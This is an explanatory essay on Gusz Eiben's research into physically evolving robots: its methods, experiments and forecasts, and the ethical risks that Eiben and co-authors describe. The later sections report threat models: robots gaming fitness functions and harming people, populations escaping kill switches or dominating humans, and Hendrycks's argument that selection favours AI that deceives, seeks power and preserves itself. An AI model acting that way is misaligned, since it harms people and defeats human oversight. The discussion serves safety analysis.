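# Gusz Eiben on evolving robots and the ethical risks of robot evolution

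## Eiben's case for evolving physical robots

A. E. Eiben, who goes by Gusz or Guszti, is a professor of artificial intelligence at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and works on robots that reproduce, learn and evolve. In the systems he proposes, a computer combines the digital specifications of two robots, adds random changes and sends the result to a workshop, which builds the new robot. Robots that do well have more offspring, so the population should improve over the generations without an engineer designing each improvement. Robots that reproduce could also do harm, and *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns*, which Eiben published in 2021 with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the philosophers Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm, argues that people must bring them under control before the technology matures.

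Eiben came to robots from mathematics. According to Emil Rijcken's interview with him, he first encountered AI while studying mathematics at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, and he earned a doctorate in computer science at Eindhoven in 1991. His early research was in evolutionary computing, which borrows reproduction and selection from biology to search for good solutions to problems. In the field's early years nobody knew quite how to tune these searches, and Eiben and three doctoral students made tuning a research subject. He also asked why a solution should have only two parents, since mathematically the number of parents is just another setting. He found that using more than two can speed up the search, and that the best number is somewhere between two and ten.

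Eiben and his British colleague Jim Smith wrote *Introduction to Evolutionary Computing* (2003), a textbook that many universities use. Eiben then turned from passive objects, such as delivery routes, to things that act. These have both a body and a brain and are much harder to evolve. His Computational Intelligence group in Amsterdam is building a prototype habitat for evolving robots, according to Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022), a type of profile that institutions pay for. VU Amsterdam lists his 2001 outstanding paper award from the field's main IEEE journal and his publications up to 2026, including one on six-rotor drones with evolved shapes.

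### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random and lets the better ones reproduce. Eiben and Nitschke, in *The Body, Brain and Environment*, describe an example, a simulation meant to evolve robots that move fast. Each robot consisted of a head holding the control board and battery, some structural bricks, and motorized hinges.

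Every robot has a genotype, the digital specification of its body and controller, and a phenotype, the robot built or simulated from that specification. The program kept a population of 100 robots. It gave each one 30 seconds to move and divided the distance between start and finish by the time. That speed was the robot's fitness, the score that determines its chances of reproducing. To select each parent, the program drew two robots and kept the fitter one, repeating this until it had 50 pairs. For each pair, it mixed the two genotypes (recombination, or crossover) and then changed some values at random (mutation). The 50 children joined the 100 existing robots, and a further round of selection cut the 150 back to 100. The program stopped after 30 generations, having generated and tested 1,550 robots.

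Nothing in this loop describes a fast robot, but the designer's choices still affect the result. The populations in this experiment settled on snake-shaped robots, and later work traced this preference to the way the genotypes encoded bodies, which favoured chains of modules. In *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, a 2015 review in *Nature*, Eiben and Smith point out a further complication with robots. In most applications the program can score a phenotype directly, but with a robot it has to score behaviour, which depends on the floor, the light and much else that the genotype does not control.

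### From software to hardware

For most of its history, evolutionary computing has stayed inside computers. In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) argued that it would soon be possible to move it into the physical world. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) made the case more fully in *Embodied artificial evolution*. Biologists explained evolution in living matter in the nineteenth century, they wrote, and computer scientists made it run in software in the twentieth. They proposed that engineers could make it run in physical objects in the twenty-first, and "Evolution of Things" is the name for that step.

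Engineers had already built objects that a computer evolved. Eiben and Smith cite an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. The algorithm tried thousands of designs, many of which an expert would probably not have drawn, and one of the results flew in space. That evolution happened in a computer and people built only the winning design, whereas in the Evolution of Things the evolutionary process is also physical.

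The 2012 paper gives four defining properties. The population consists of physical units. Reproduction makes new objects and selection eliminates some, so there is birth and death. The environment drives selection, alone or together with a task set by the user. No central program runs the cycle, and individuals "decide" when and with whom to mate. Both bacteria and robots could meet this description. Robots with fixed bodies that evolve only their control software do not fully meet it, and the paper calls such systems weakly embodied. It also says the fourth property is not strictly necessary, so the definition is compatible with Eiben's later insistence that all new robots be built in one facility that people can shut down.

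The same paper lists six challenges:

1. Body types. Researchers have to find physical constructs that a system can produce and reproduce.
2. How to start. Robots with a stock of modules can assemble copies of themselves, but no robot could copy the motors, gears and microelectronics inside the modules.
3. How to stop. A population might grow out of control, so people need a kill switch, and one that evolution cannot get around.
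4. Speed. Medical nanorobots would have a few hours to adapt to a patient's body, while explorers on Mars could take months.
5. Control of the process. Users need to steer a population as it evolves, and to freeze it once the robots have the right properties.
6. Body and mind together. A newborn robot may inherit a brain that does not suit its body, so it has to learn soon after birth.

In *Grand Challenges for Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), Eiben added three goals for measuring the field's progress: an evolved robot whose design is as surprising as the first kangaroo was to Europeans, physical robots that reproduce, and robot evolution that never has to end. *Evolutionary robotics* (2015), a survey by Stéphane Doncieux, Nicolas Bredeche, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Eiben, listed lessons from two decades of experiments, including that robots evolved in simulation mostly fail when built. Eiben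 repeated the six challenges of 2012 in *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) and wrote that nobody had yet built the system they describe.

### Designs for places nobody can specify

Eiben's engineering argument for evolving physical robots starts from environments that are complicated, changeable and poorly known. Conventional design works well in a warehouse, where engineers know the conditions beforehand. But engineers who need robots to monitor a remote rainforest don't know what kind of body to start from. They can't tell whether the robots should have legs, wheels or both, or whether they should be small enough to slip through gaps in the vegetation or heavy enough to crush it.

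Eiben proposes a robot breeding farm. The team builds a mock-up of the forest, perhaps in a garden, and lets robots evolve there under supervision, much as a farmer decides which bull and cow will have calves. When a good design turns up, the team stops the process and manufactures copies. Eiben told Rijcken that his collaboration with York, Bristol and Edinburgh was aiming to use this method to develop robots that clean up nuclear power plants, but that the project would need another round of funding to get there.

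On another planet, evolution would not stop. Eiben imagines a factory that arrives with a store of processors, motors and cameras, or makes its materials from local soil and gases. Robots that cannot cope with the conditions drop out of the population. The rest are built to prefer partners that do their job well, so the population gets better at surviving and at preparing the planet for people, and it readjusts when conditions change. No human would direct this process, and Eiben accepts that this raises safety questions that a breeding farm does not.

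Both schemes are examples of what Eiben calls second-order engineering, in which people build an evolutionary system that produces the robot. In first-order engineering, they analyse a problem and design a robot for it themselves. Second-order engineers still choose the language in which genotypes describe robots, the rules of mutation and recombination, the fitness function, the conditions for reproduction and the methods by which young robots learn, but they don't design any particular machine.

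Eiben and Smith quote a saying that an evolutionary algorithm is "the second best solver for any problem". A method tailored to the problem will often beat it but may take years to develop. The engineering argument for evolution is therefore strongest where nobody understands the problem well enough to tailor a method to it, and a rainforest seems a fair example. But to build a useful mock-up for the breeding farm, the team must already know which features of the forest matter, a weakness Eiben does not dwell on. A poor mock-up will produce robots suited to the mock-up rather than the forest. The planetary version needs no mock-up, but it gives up supervision.

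Trial and error also takes much longer with physical robots. A computer can easily simulate 1,550 robots, but a workshop that finished one a day would need more than four years to build that many. Eiben concedes in the 2021 paper that evolution in the real world will not work unless it is very sample efficient, meaning that it reaches good performance after building and testing few robots. VU Amsterdam's *Guszti Eiben in Volkskrant* (2024), a summary of a Dutch newspaper article, also notes that his method is not an effective way to design care or household robots.

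### An instrument for biology

Biologists have only one history of life to study. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith complained in 1992 that "we cannot wait for interstellar flight to provide us with a second", and concluded that finding general laws of evolution requires studying artificial systems. Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, compare a habitat of evolving robots to a telescope or a cyclotron. Researchers could set the conditions, log everything each robot does, and run the same history several times, which they cannot do with animals such as finches. They could study what evolution minimally requires, or how bodies and brains shape each other. Physical robots have an advantage over simulated ones because they cannot break the laws of physics, whereas simulated robots can exploit errors in the program.

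An obvious objection is that robots have no cells or metabolism, so findings about them may not apply to animals. Eiben admitted in 2014 that technology could reproduce only the large-scale mechanisms of selection, reproduction and heredity, not the underlying chemistry. Those mechanisms may be enough for some questions. The 2015 survey cites studies of the evolution of cooperation and communication that used real or simulated robots and appeared in leading biology journals, as proof that biologists consider the work relevant. The argument from biology does not depend on robots becoming useful or clever.

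### A route to artificial intelligence

Eiben's largest claim, as VU Amsterdam's *Robotic evolution* summarizes it, is that artificial intelligence can develop through artificial evolution because intelligence can develop through evolution. The premise is secure, but the conclusion needs more support, since natural evolution took billions of years and used mechanisms that biologists only partly understand. Eiben replies that evolutionary computing already works by copying the principles and ignoring most of the biological detail. He is less sure about the time needed, and in 2021 he left open whether good robots would take weeks or millennia. The 2022 profile of his group calls the idea that evolution can produce robots for all sorts of environments and tasks a "working hypothesis", and that description seems to fit the claim about intelligence too.

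Eiben told Rijcken that every form of intelligence we know of has a body. He takes this as a sign that intelligence needs one, which is a reason to evolve robots and not just software. He also described an experiment in which he and two colleagues designed simulated robots so that any brain would work in any body, generated 25 of each, and scored all 625 combinations. Changing the body while keeping the same brain affected the scores more than changing the brain while keeping the same body. Eiben warned that this result may depend on the set-up. A larger limitation is that all 625 robots had bodies, so the experiment cannot show that intelligence is impossible without one.

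The observation that known intelligences have bodies has a similar problem. Until recently they were all animals, and evolution produces only creatures with bodies. Animals may have bodies because of how evolution works, in which case the observation is little evidence that thinking requires one.

By late 2026, AI models with no bodies were also doing original mathematics. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that an unreleased model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had solved or made progress on 372 problems. The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026), described how OpenAI's AI had that month disproved a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Researchers had built many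 other results on that conjecture. We would call this work intelligent if a person had done it. Eiben could hardly object to judging by results, since he told Rijcken that a robot whose actions meet our moral standards could count as moral whatever mechanism drives it. The claim that all intelligence needs a body therefore looks wrong.

Eiben's emphasis on adaptability is a better reply. In VU Amsterdam's *Are the robots taking over?* he says that humans stand out for their enormous ability to learn and adapt to their surroundings. He also distinguishes machine learning, in which people feed data to an algorithm, from "learning machines", which produce their own data by acting. A newborn robot with five legs and a camera on the wrong side has no data from earlier robots like it, so it has to learn by trying movements and seeing what happens. Mathematics is an easier setting because the rules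 are explicit and a computer can often check the answer. A model could therefore be good at proving theorems but unable to control an unfamiliar body.

That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't rule out adaptable software. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test that puts AI models in unfamiliar interactive environments, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Eiben can still make a narrower claim about adapting in the physical world, with its friction, noise and wear.

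The need for a body does not by itself justify evolution, because an engineer can design a robot and train its controller with a learning algorithm. Eiben needs a further reason to evolve the bodies, and the 2015 survey offers one. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves its behaviour through rewards, can tune the controller of a given robot but is usually a poor tool for finding out what shape the robot should have, whereas evolution can search through shapes and controllers together.

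## How robots would reproduce and learn, and what experiments have shown

An evolved robot may have a motor that neither parent had, and so inherit no commands for driving it, whereas a calf has much the same body as its parents. Eiben's solution is to make every new robot learn to use its body before it may reproduce.

### The Triangle of Life

The Triangle of Life, which Eiben and six colleagues published in 2013, is a life cycle that runs from a robot's own conception to the conception of its child. It has three stages:

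1. Construction, or morphogenesis. A workshop turns the genotype into a working robot. Eiben considers this the hardest technical step.
2. Infancy. The body stays fixed while the robot tries out different controllers, and a camera system or a person supervises. It practises skills that depend on its body, such as walking, avoiding obstacles and grasping. Wireless communication works the same way in any body, so engineers can install it beforehand. Infancy ends with a test. A robot that passes becomes a fertile adult, and the operators recycle one that fails.
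3. Maturity. The robot works, tries to survive and reproduces. It can continue to learn, but without a supervisor.

An EvoSphere has a Robot Fabricator that builds the robots, a Training Facility for infant robots, and an Arena where the adults live and work. Using a single fabricator is also a safety measure.

Eiben's rule makes infant robots infertile to keep the genes of poor newcomers out of the population. The roboticist Nick Cheney and colleagues proposed instead that a robot with a new body should be allowed to have offspring while it adapts, and that the algorithm should protect it from elimination during that time. This gives newcomers time to catch up with robots that have already adapted.

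Eiben also sorts evolving robot systems into four types, according to where people help:

| | People help with selection | Selection runs without people |
|---|---|---|
| **People help build the robots** | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| **Construction runs without people** | Type 3 | Type 4 |

He uses the breeding farm as his example of Type 1 and the colony on another planet as his example of Type 4. The classification is useful because a team can start with the easier types. No 3D printer can make good motors or circuit boards, so someone may have to fit them by hand, but the robots still inherit features from their parents and compete. The environment does some of the selecting on its own, but an algorithm or a human breeder has to choose the mates.

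### Why a newborn robot has to learn

In a 2020 paper titled "If it evolves it needs to learn", Eiben and Emma Hart, a computer scientist at Edinburgh Napier University, argue that evolving robots need to learn, partly because the brain a robot inherits may not fit its body. Even when the two fit, the inherited brain is only one of a huge number that could drive the body, and a better one probably exists.

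Learning also takes much less time than building. In 2021 Eiben made a rough estimate, assuming that a robot takes 12 hours to build, a new controller takes 10 seconds to install, and a test lasts one minute. Building and testing 1,000 robots one after another then takes about 12,000 hours, or 501 days. Testing 1,000 controllers in an existing robot takes 70,000 seconds, which is less than a day. In his 2022 keynote slides, *Evoling Embodied Intelligence*, Eiben reported that 100 to 150 trials can be enough for a newborn robot. At the rates he assumed in 2021, 100 trials would add about two hours to a 12-hour build.

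The learning method has to work for bodies nobody has seen before, so engineers can't tailor it to a particular robot. One candidate is Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how well different controller settings are likely to work and uses it to choose the next trial. According to the slides, it learned faster than the other methods in a comparison on evolved robots.

### Avoiding wasted robots

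Natural evolution produces many animals that die young, but a workshop that needs 12 hours per robot would lose too much time building robots that fail. Eiben therefore recommends genotype filters, which are checks that a computer runs before the workshop starts building. One check is whether the fabricator can make the body at all. The parts might overlap, or the printer might be unable to produce an overhang. Another is whether the robot could function, since it would need a battery and at least one motor. Filters save time, but they limit what evolution can find, because a promising body that the fabricator can't build is never tested.

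A second proposal is to breed simulated and physical robots together. Robots evolved in simulation often fail when built, a problem called the reality gap. Eiben and colleagues would therefore run a simulated and a physical population at the same time, with all genotypes in the same format. A child could then have one simulated and one physical parent, and the operators could build it, simulate it, or both. Evolution would search through designs faster in simulation, and the physical population would supply features that work in reality. Results from the physical robots could also help correct the simulator.

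### What engineers have built

In May 2016 Eiben's group completed its Robot Baby Project. *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo et al., 2017) describes how two robots, a blue "spider" and a green "gecko", produced a child. The researchers designed both parents themselves, printed the parts and assembled them by hand, which took about a day per robot. Each parent started with a random controller and had to learn to walk. An overhead camera measured how far the robot moved, and after about 30 trials, or 20 to 30 minutes, the robot could cross the arena. An average of 1.5 motors broke in each learning run, and the robots did much worse than their simulated versions.

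Two red lights marked a mating area in a corner. A robot that could walk there counted as an adult and exchanged messages with any other robot that had arrived. When both agreed to mate, they sent their genotypes to a server, which swapped parts of the two genotypes and mutated the result. The researchers then built the child from the new genotype.

In Eiben's scheme this was a Type 2 system, since people built the robots and the robots chose their own mates. But each parent had only one possible partner and accepted it automatically, so there was no real selection. The experiment showed one cycle of reproduction, which evolution would have to repeat many times, and Jelisavcic and colleagues say they did not create an evolving population.

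They also estimated that an arena of 80 square metres would be large enough for a longer experiment, and that if they printed the parts in advance, they could build at least six robots a day and about 100 in a month. In Revolve, the group's simulator for modular robots, a population became much better at moving within 100 births. A month of physical evolution might therefore have shown some progress if real robots improved as quickly as simulated ones. The group did not get to test this because it lacked the money for the next big step, as VU Magazine (2018) reported.

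In 2018, a British research council gave more than two million euros to the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between Amsterdam, York, Bristol and Edinburgh that ran until 2022. Alan Winfield of the Bristol team described the plan in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018). A "birth clinic" would pick ready-made sensors, motors and circuits from a store and print a body around them. The robots would train in a nursery and then be tested in a mock nuclear plant, and software would arrange matings between real and virtual robots. According to VU Magazine, the robots would be no larger than a football and would map the plant and clean it up.

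The project produced a working fabricator in Bristol. In 2021 Eiben knew of only one other, at Cambridge, where a robot arm built simple robots by stacking and gluing cubes. He knew of no working training facility. The team learned that automated assembly rules out some bodies that look good in simulation, which is one reason for the filters. Eiben told Rijcken that the clean-up robots would take another four years of funding.

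People still did much of the work in these experiments. In the Robot Baby Project, they designed the first generation, assembled every robot and changed the batteries between learning runs, while the robots handled learning and mating. Researchers at Bristol automated the assembly, but used parts made elsewhere. In 2021, Eiben listed automatic scoring of robots' behaviour among the work still to be done. Both infancy and selection need it to run unattended.

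The Cambridge system had gone further than Robot Baby in one respect, by building and testing a physical robot for each genotype during an evolutionary run. Its robots had no sensors, an external computer controlled them, and in some experiments people had to help build them. The biologist John Long had also evolved swimming robots to study the origin of backbones, but building a generation by hand could take weeks, so his team managed only a few generations per experiment.

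### Bodies against brains

Most of the other evidence comes from simulation. Eiben's test of 25 bodies and 25 brains found that bodies mattered more. *Analysing the Relative Importance of Robot Brains and Bodies* describes the method. The researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each body and a column for each brain, then measured how much the scores varied within each row and column. If the scores in a row are close together, it hardly matters which brain that body has.

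Eiben's 2022 slides show a version of the table with rows and columns numbered up to 100. The standard deviations add up to 682 for fixed bodies and 1,099 for fixed brains. But the outcome depends heavily on the sample. If the bodies happen to differ from one another more than the brains do, bodies will seem more important.

### Does learning help evolution choose good bodies?

*The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (Luo, Stuurman and colleagues, 2021) compared simulated evolution with and without an infancy in which robots learn. Jacintha Ellers, who co-wrote the ethics paper with Eiben, was also a co-author of this study. Robots that learned performed better, and evolution needed fewer generations. The benefit of learning also grew over time, which suggests that evolution was producing bodies that were easier to train.

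A later experiment, reported in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2025), complicates this result. It used Revolve2, a newer version of the Amsterdam simulator, to evolve robots that had to cross rough ground. Each generation had 200 new robots, and in half of the set-ups each robot got 30 learning trials. When the best robots survived from one generation to the next, the top score after 166 generations averaged 12.8 with learning and 8.8 without.

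But the learning robots had used 30 times as many trials. When the researchers compared runs with the same total number of trials, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They then gave 500 extra trials to robots that had evolved without learning, and the top score rose to 11.1. Evolution had evidently produced good bodies without good controllers. The robots that had evolved with learning did not get extra trials, so the remaining gap probably understates the real difference.

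The right comparison depends on whether the robots are simulated or built. In a simulator, a trial uses computing time whether the body is new or old, so it makes sense to count trials. In a workshop, bodies are expensive, so it makes sense to count robots, which favours learning. Even so, 166 generations of 200 robots is about 33,000 robots, and at Eiben's figure of 12 hours each, a single fabricator would need 45 years to build them.

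Mertan and Cheney (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether evolution picks good bodies, reported in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*. They used simulated soft robots made of up to nine squares, some of which act as muscles. They trained a controller for each of the 1,305,840 usable bodies, which gave them a good estimate of how well each body could do. They then ran three evolutionary algorithms 100 times each, counting a run as a success if it ended with one of the 308 bodies in the top 30% of the range of scores. The algorithms succeeded only 17, 22 and 13 times.

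Some runs got stuck on a body that differed from a better one by a single square. When a mutation changed the body, the robot still had a controller that suited the old one, so it scored badly and the algorithm often discarded it. As a check, Mertan and Cheney ran a search that used each body's estimated potential. It consistently found near-optimal bodies with less computation.

This supports Eiben and Hart's view that a new body needs time to learn before anyone judges it. It also shows that a short infancy may not be enough. The ranking of the best bodies early in training was almost unrelated to their final ranking, because some learned slowly but ended up very good. The algorithm with 13 successes was a version of Cheney's own method for protecting new bodies, though it also produced the best robot of the experiment.

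Two other studies point to the same weakness. In *On the challenges of jointly optimising robot morphology and control*, Le Goff and Hart (2021) gave every new body a learning period, but evolution still settled on mediocre bodies too early, whether the learning method was weak or strong. In *Robots Need Some Education*, a doctoral thesis that Eiben supervised, van Diggelen (2025) found that learning can push evolution towards simple bodies that learn quickly. Learning can also widen the reality gap, because robots learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Infancy is a sensible way to address the mismatch between bodies and brains, but its length and final test affect which bodies survive.

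### Passing on what robots learn

The robots in the Robot Baby Project learned to walk from scratch, but they could not pass on what they had learned to their child. Lamarckian inheritance would allow this, and Mertan and Cheney's experiment gives an indirect reason to think it would help. For two of the five best bodies, a new controller trained from scratch was very unlikely to match the one that had developed over a long line of changing bodies. Controllers may improve by having to work in several bodies, which Lamarckian inheritance would require them to do.

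Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Lamarck's Revenge*, tested the idea in simulated robots whose bodies and brains both evolved, and found that passing on learned controllers improved evolution. But what a parent learned may be wrong for its child if the world has changed. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, tested this in simulated soft robots, over 100 generations and 20 runs per set-up. On rough ground, children benefited from what their parents had learned, however much the terrain changed between generations. When the direction in which the robots had to move was reversed every generation, robots that inherited learned controllers did worse than robots that inherited only the settings their parents were born with. Adding a sensor that showed the right direction restored the advantage of inheriting learned controllers.

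The results are fairly encouraging for using such robots in a rainforest or on another planet. Inherited learning did harm only when a change called for the opposite behaviour and the robots could not detect it. But the experiment tested only a few kinds of change, and none that required a different body.

Robots can also learn from robots other than their parents. In 2015 Heinerman, Drupsteen and Eiben found that robots with identical bodies got better controllers sooner when they shared what they had learned, and that combining sharing with individual learning was beneficial. *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to simulated robots with different bodies. Each robot copied controllers from the previous generation for the first eight of its 50 trials. They clearly outperformed robots that learned alone with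 the same number of trials, and learning from several teachers gave more consistent results than learning from one.

### Eiben's forecasts and the position in 2026

In 2021 Eiben expected working fabricators, training facilities and arenas to come together in one system within five to ten years. He told Rijcken that robot breeding farms were possible within five years with enough funding, and that robots evolving unsupervised in space would take another 10 to 15 years. In his October 2022 slides, he put the first real EvoSphere and the first breeding farms less than five years away, with people doing much of the work. He put systems that reproduce and select without people 5 to 15 years away, and robot colonies for mining or terraforming more than 15 years away.

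Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests the field is behind the early part of this schedule. De Bruin's and Mertan's teams evolved their robots entirely in simulation, and the Revolve2 study left physical construction to future work. Van Diggelen tested most of the thesis's learning methods on real robots but still described fully automatic assembly as something for the future. According to the thesis, the shortage of real-world experiments makes the field look infeasible to engineers.

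Robot learning seems to be advancing faster than robot construction. In November 2026 Robohub reported a new method for training robot swarms so that their behaviour transfers reliably from simulation to real robots. This could shorten infancy and make simulated parents more useful, but it doesn't address how to build the robots' bodies.

The 2022 forecast of a first EvoSphere has less than a year left and will probably prove wrong. The 2021 forecast runs until 2031 and could still come true, since researchers in Bristol have shown that a machine can assemble robots, and researchers in Amsterdam have shown that real robots can learn to walk and then mate. Eiben said the breeding farms would depend on funding, and the Autonomous Robot Evolution grant ended in 2022, so a missed date may be due to a lack of money as much as a flaw in the method.

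## The dangers Eiben and co-authors describe, and whether they can be contained

Slow progress leaves time to think about safety. In *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns*, Eiben, Ellers, Meynen and Nyholm urge researchers to use that time, warning that researchers who wait until evolving robots cause problems will most probably be too late.

Eiben and his co-authors argue that evolving robots pose risks because they can multiply without anyone deciding to make more of them, and because random changes to their genotypes can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Second-order engineering gives people less influence over the final robot than designing it directly. Evolution also produces many failures for every success, and a system that builds a large number of arbitrary robots is more likely to build a harmful one by accident. Major evolutionary changes are hard to foresee because they often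 come from old parts taking on new functions.

Robots with only animal-level intelligence could do serious harm because they have bodies, and simple robots might achieve together what none could do alone, as ants and wasps do. Inspecting existing robots is not enough, since their descendants may be quite different.

### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

The paper describes three risks and connects each to a different part of the evolutionary process. Multiplication risk comes from reproduction. If robots reproduce quickly, they could use up the space, energy and raw materials in an area. The paper compares this to a plague of locusts, in which each insect is harmless but the swarm can strip a vast area of crops and cause a famine.

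Robots could multiply much faster if they could also build the machinery that makes robots. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Eiben and Alex Ellery, an aerospace engineer at Carleton University in Canada, discuss machines that would copy themselves on the Moon. If each machine made two copies per generation, there would be about two million machines after 13 generations. A single fabricator that takes 12 hours per robot would need more than 2,700 years to make that many.

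Maladaptation risk arises because selection favours the robots that do the task best, whatever the side effects. Robots might pull down houses for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the most extreme cases, they could hurt people who got in their way. The name is a little misleading, because these robots would be very well adapted to their task. Designers could make the fitness function penalize damage, but only the kinds they had thought of. Simulated robots already exploit errors in simulators, so physical robots may well exploit gaps in a fitness function.

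Robots could come to dominate people if they became superior intellectually, physically or "emotionally", meaning more stable and consistent. This risk does not come directly from selection. Superior robots might start arranging our lives for us, as a parent decides where a child may play. Even if they did so benevolently and hurt no one, people would lose some autonomy. The paper says little about how this would happen. Robots as clever as locusts could exhaust a region's resources, but they could hardly manage human affairs. The point about animal-level intelligence therefore supports the first two risks much better than domination.

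### The three safeguards

The most concrete safeguard is centralised reproduction. Robots could have offspring only at a reproduction centre, where people would keep count of them, limit daily production and test each robot before releasing it. A "kill switch" would shut the centre down and so stop evolution. Eiben told Rijcken that he rejects any robotic equivalent of laying eggs, pregnancy or cell division, because these would let robots reproduce anywhere.

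He also acknowledged that existing robots would keep running after the centre closed. The switch therefore works well against multiplication but only partly against maladaptation. If 1,000 robots had already learned to dismantle houses, closing the centre would prevent new ones from being made, but the 1,000 would continue. Operators would also need a way to stop individual robots.

In 2012 Eiben and colleagues suggested working in secure, isolated sites, like the laboratories where biologists study dangerous germs. They pointed out that isolation would defeat the purpose of some applications, such as robot companions or medical nanorobots.

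As a second safeguard, engineers would simulate the population's future and step in if the simulation showed trouble. They could collect far more data than biologists can, because a robot can record its own sensor readings, actions and internal processes. Eiben and his co-authors admit that predicting real-world robot evolution is currently beyond reach, and that some of the limits may be fundamental. They respond that weather and epidemic models are useful without being exact. But forecasters can check those models against long records, and there would be no such records for the first evolving population of robots.

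The third safeguard, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to build values into the robots so that they do not adopt goals that endanger people. For instance, they might have no wish to reproduce outside the centre. This is the least specific of the three proposals, because the paper does not explain how to write such a value into a controller.

The co-authors concede that an evolving population may outgrow any fixed set of safeguards, so people would have to keep revising them.

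### The builders who were not worried

Fumiya Iida and Luzius Brodbeck have experience evolving physical robots from their work on the Cambridge system, which produced crawling robots made of one to five motorized cubes. The fittest robots of the last generation moved twice as fast as the fittest of the first.

In *How we built a robot that can evolve*, Iida argues that engineers build technology piece by piece and understand how each piece works, so evolving robots "will always be, within our expected boundaries and control". Iida agrees that people should monitor such systems carefully, but worries that undue fear could stifle research that might teach us how creativity works.

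Brodbeck's argument is more practical. According to Science Business' *My smart robot is capable of evolving* (2015), the Cambridge robot took about a year and a half to build and could make only small arrangements of cubes. Brodbeck said that anyone who saw how much work goes into robots would worry less about a takeover "any time soon".

That prediction has held up well. Eleven years later, most robot evolution still happens in simulation, and no robot can make its own motors or microchips. A runaway population would need a supply of both, which is a better reason than any of the safeguards not to worry about robots on Earth in the next few years.

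Iida's "always" is harder to defend. The boundaries were narrow in the Cambridge experiment because no arrangement of five cubes can do much besides crawl. They widen as engineers make more parts available. Iida also reports that some of the designs surprised the team, which shows that understanding every component is not enough to predict what evolution will produce from them. Although the Cambridge offspring were too simple to build robots themselves, Iida sees no reason why later ones could not.

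### Should some machines be forbidden to evolve?

Ellery and Eiben take the opposite view for one kind of machine. Ellery wants self-replicating machines to build infrastructure on the Moon from local materials. These machines are useful because there can be so many of them, and they do not need to change. Ellery and Eiben therefore propose letting them multiply but preventing them from evolving.

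Error-correcting codes, which spacecraft use to repair garbled messages, would repair copying errors in the machines' genetic instructions, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. A counter could limit the number of generations, much as the shortening ends of chromosomes limit how often a cell can divide. The machines would have fixed neural networks, so they could not learn while working, and they could receive messages but not send them to one another. One kill switch would rely on the machines' need for sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon. People could stop replication by no longer sending salt from Earth. The second would be a central store at the lunar south pole that controls the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium.

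This supports a strong case for forbidding machines to evolve. Growth and change are most dangerous together, and a self-replicator already has growth. Engineers who want new designs can evolve them in a simulator and build only the best one. Ellery and Eiben doubt that people can fully control how self-replicating machines evolve, although farmers have long steered evolution by choosing which animals breed. They write that "partial control is no control", and consider partial control worse than none because it gives people an illusion of safety.

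This argument is convincing for machines that copy themselves. If a shutdown destroys 90% of them and each survivor makes two copies per generation, the population will return to its old size in just over two generations. Robots that depend on a factory cannot recover this way, so partial control over them is useful. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to separate evolution from self-replication than to ban evolution altogether.

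In their 2019 paper, Ellery and Eiben considered central manufacture for the Moon machines and judged it impractical, because it would remove the exponential growth that makes the machines attractive. People who want a large robot workforce quickly will have the same reason to give up the safeguard of centralised reproduction.

### Darwinian arguments about AI in general

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a broader argument about all AI systems. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions as companies and armies copy and modify whatever works. An AI with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", so the second will tend to do better and spread. Over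 time, selection would favour AI systems that deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves.

Eiben's robots meet the conditions for evolution by design, while Hendrycks has to argue that commercial AI meets them. But the harmful pressure in Hendrycks's account comes from competition, and a research group breeding rainforest robots would face little of it. Hendrycks's argument would apply more strongly if several companies sold evolved robots, because the company that spent least on testing could charge the lowest price.

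In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related argument in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They agree with Eiben's group that harm does not require superior intelligence. A statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The statement also recommends the same main safeguard as Eiben's group, central human control of reproduction, and says this control must be absolute.

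Müller and colleagues worry about breeding too. Farmers made animals easier to handle over thousands of years, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make their systems harder to control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he treats the breeder scenario as domestication, and in *What Does AI Want?*, he says that today's AI is fully domesticated and has no drive to survive. Breeders also managed for millennia without understanding genetics, so people can domesticate something without understanding its inner workings.
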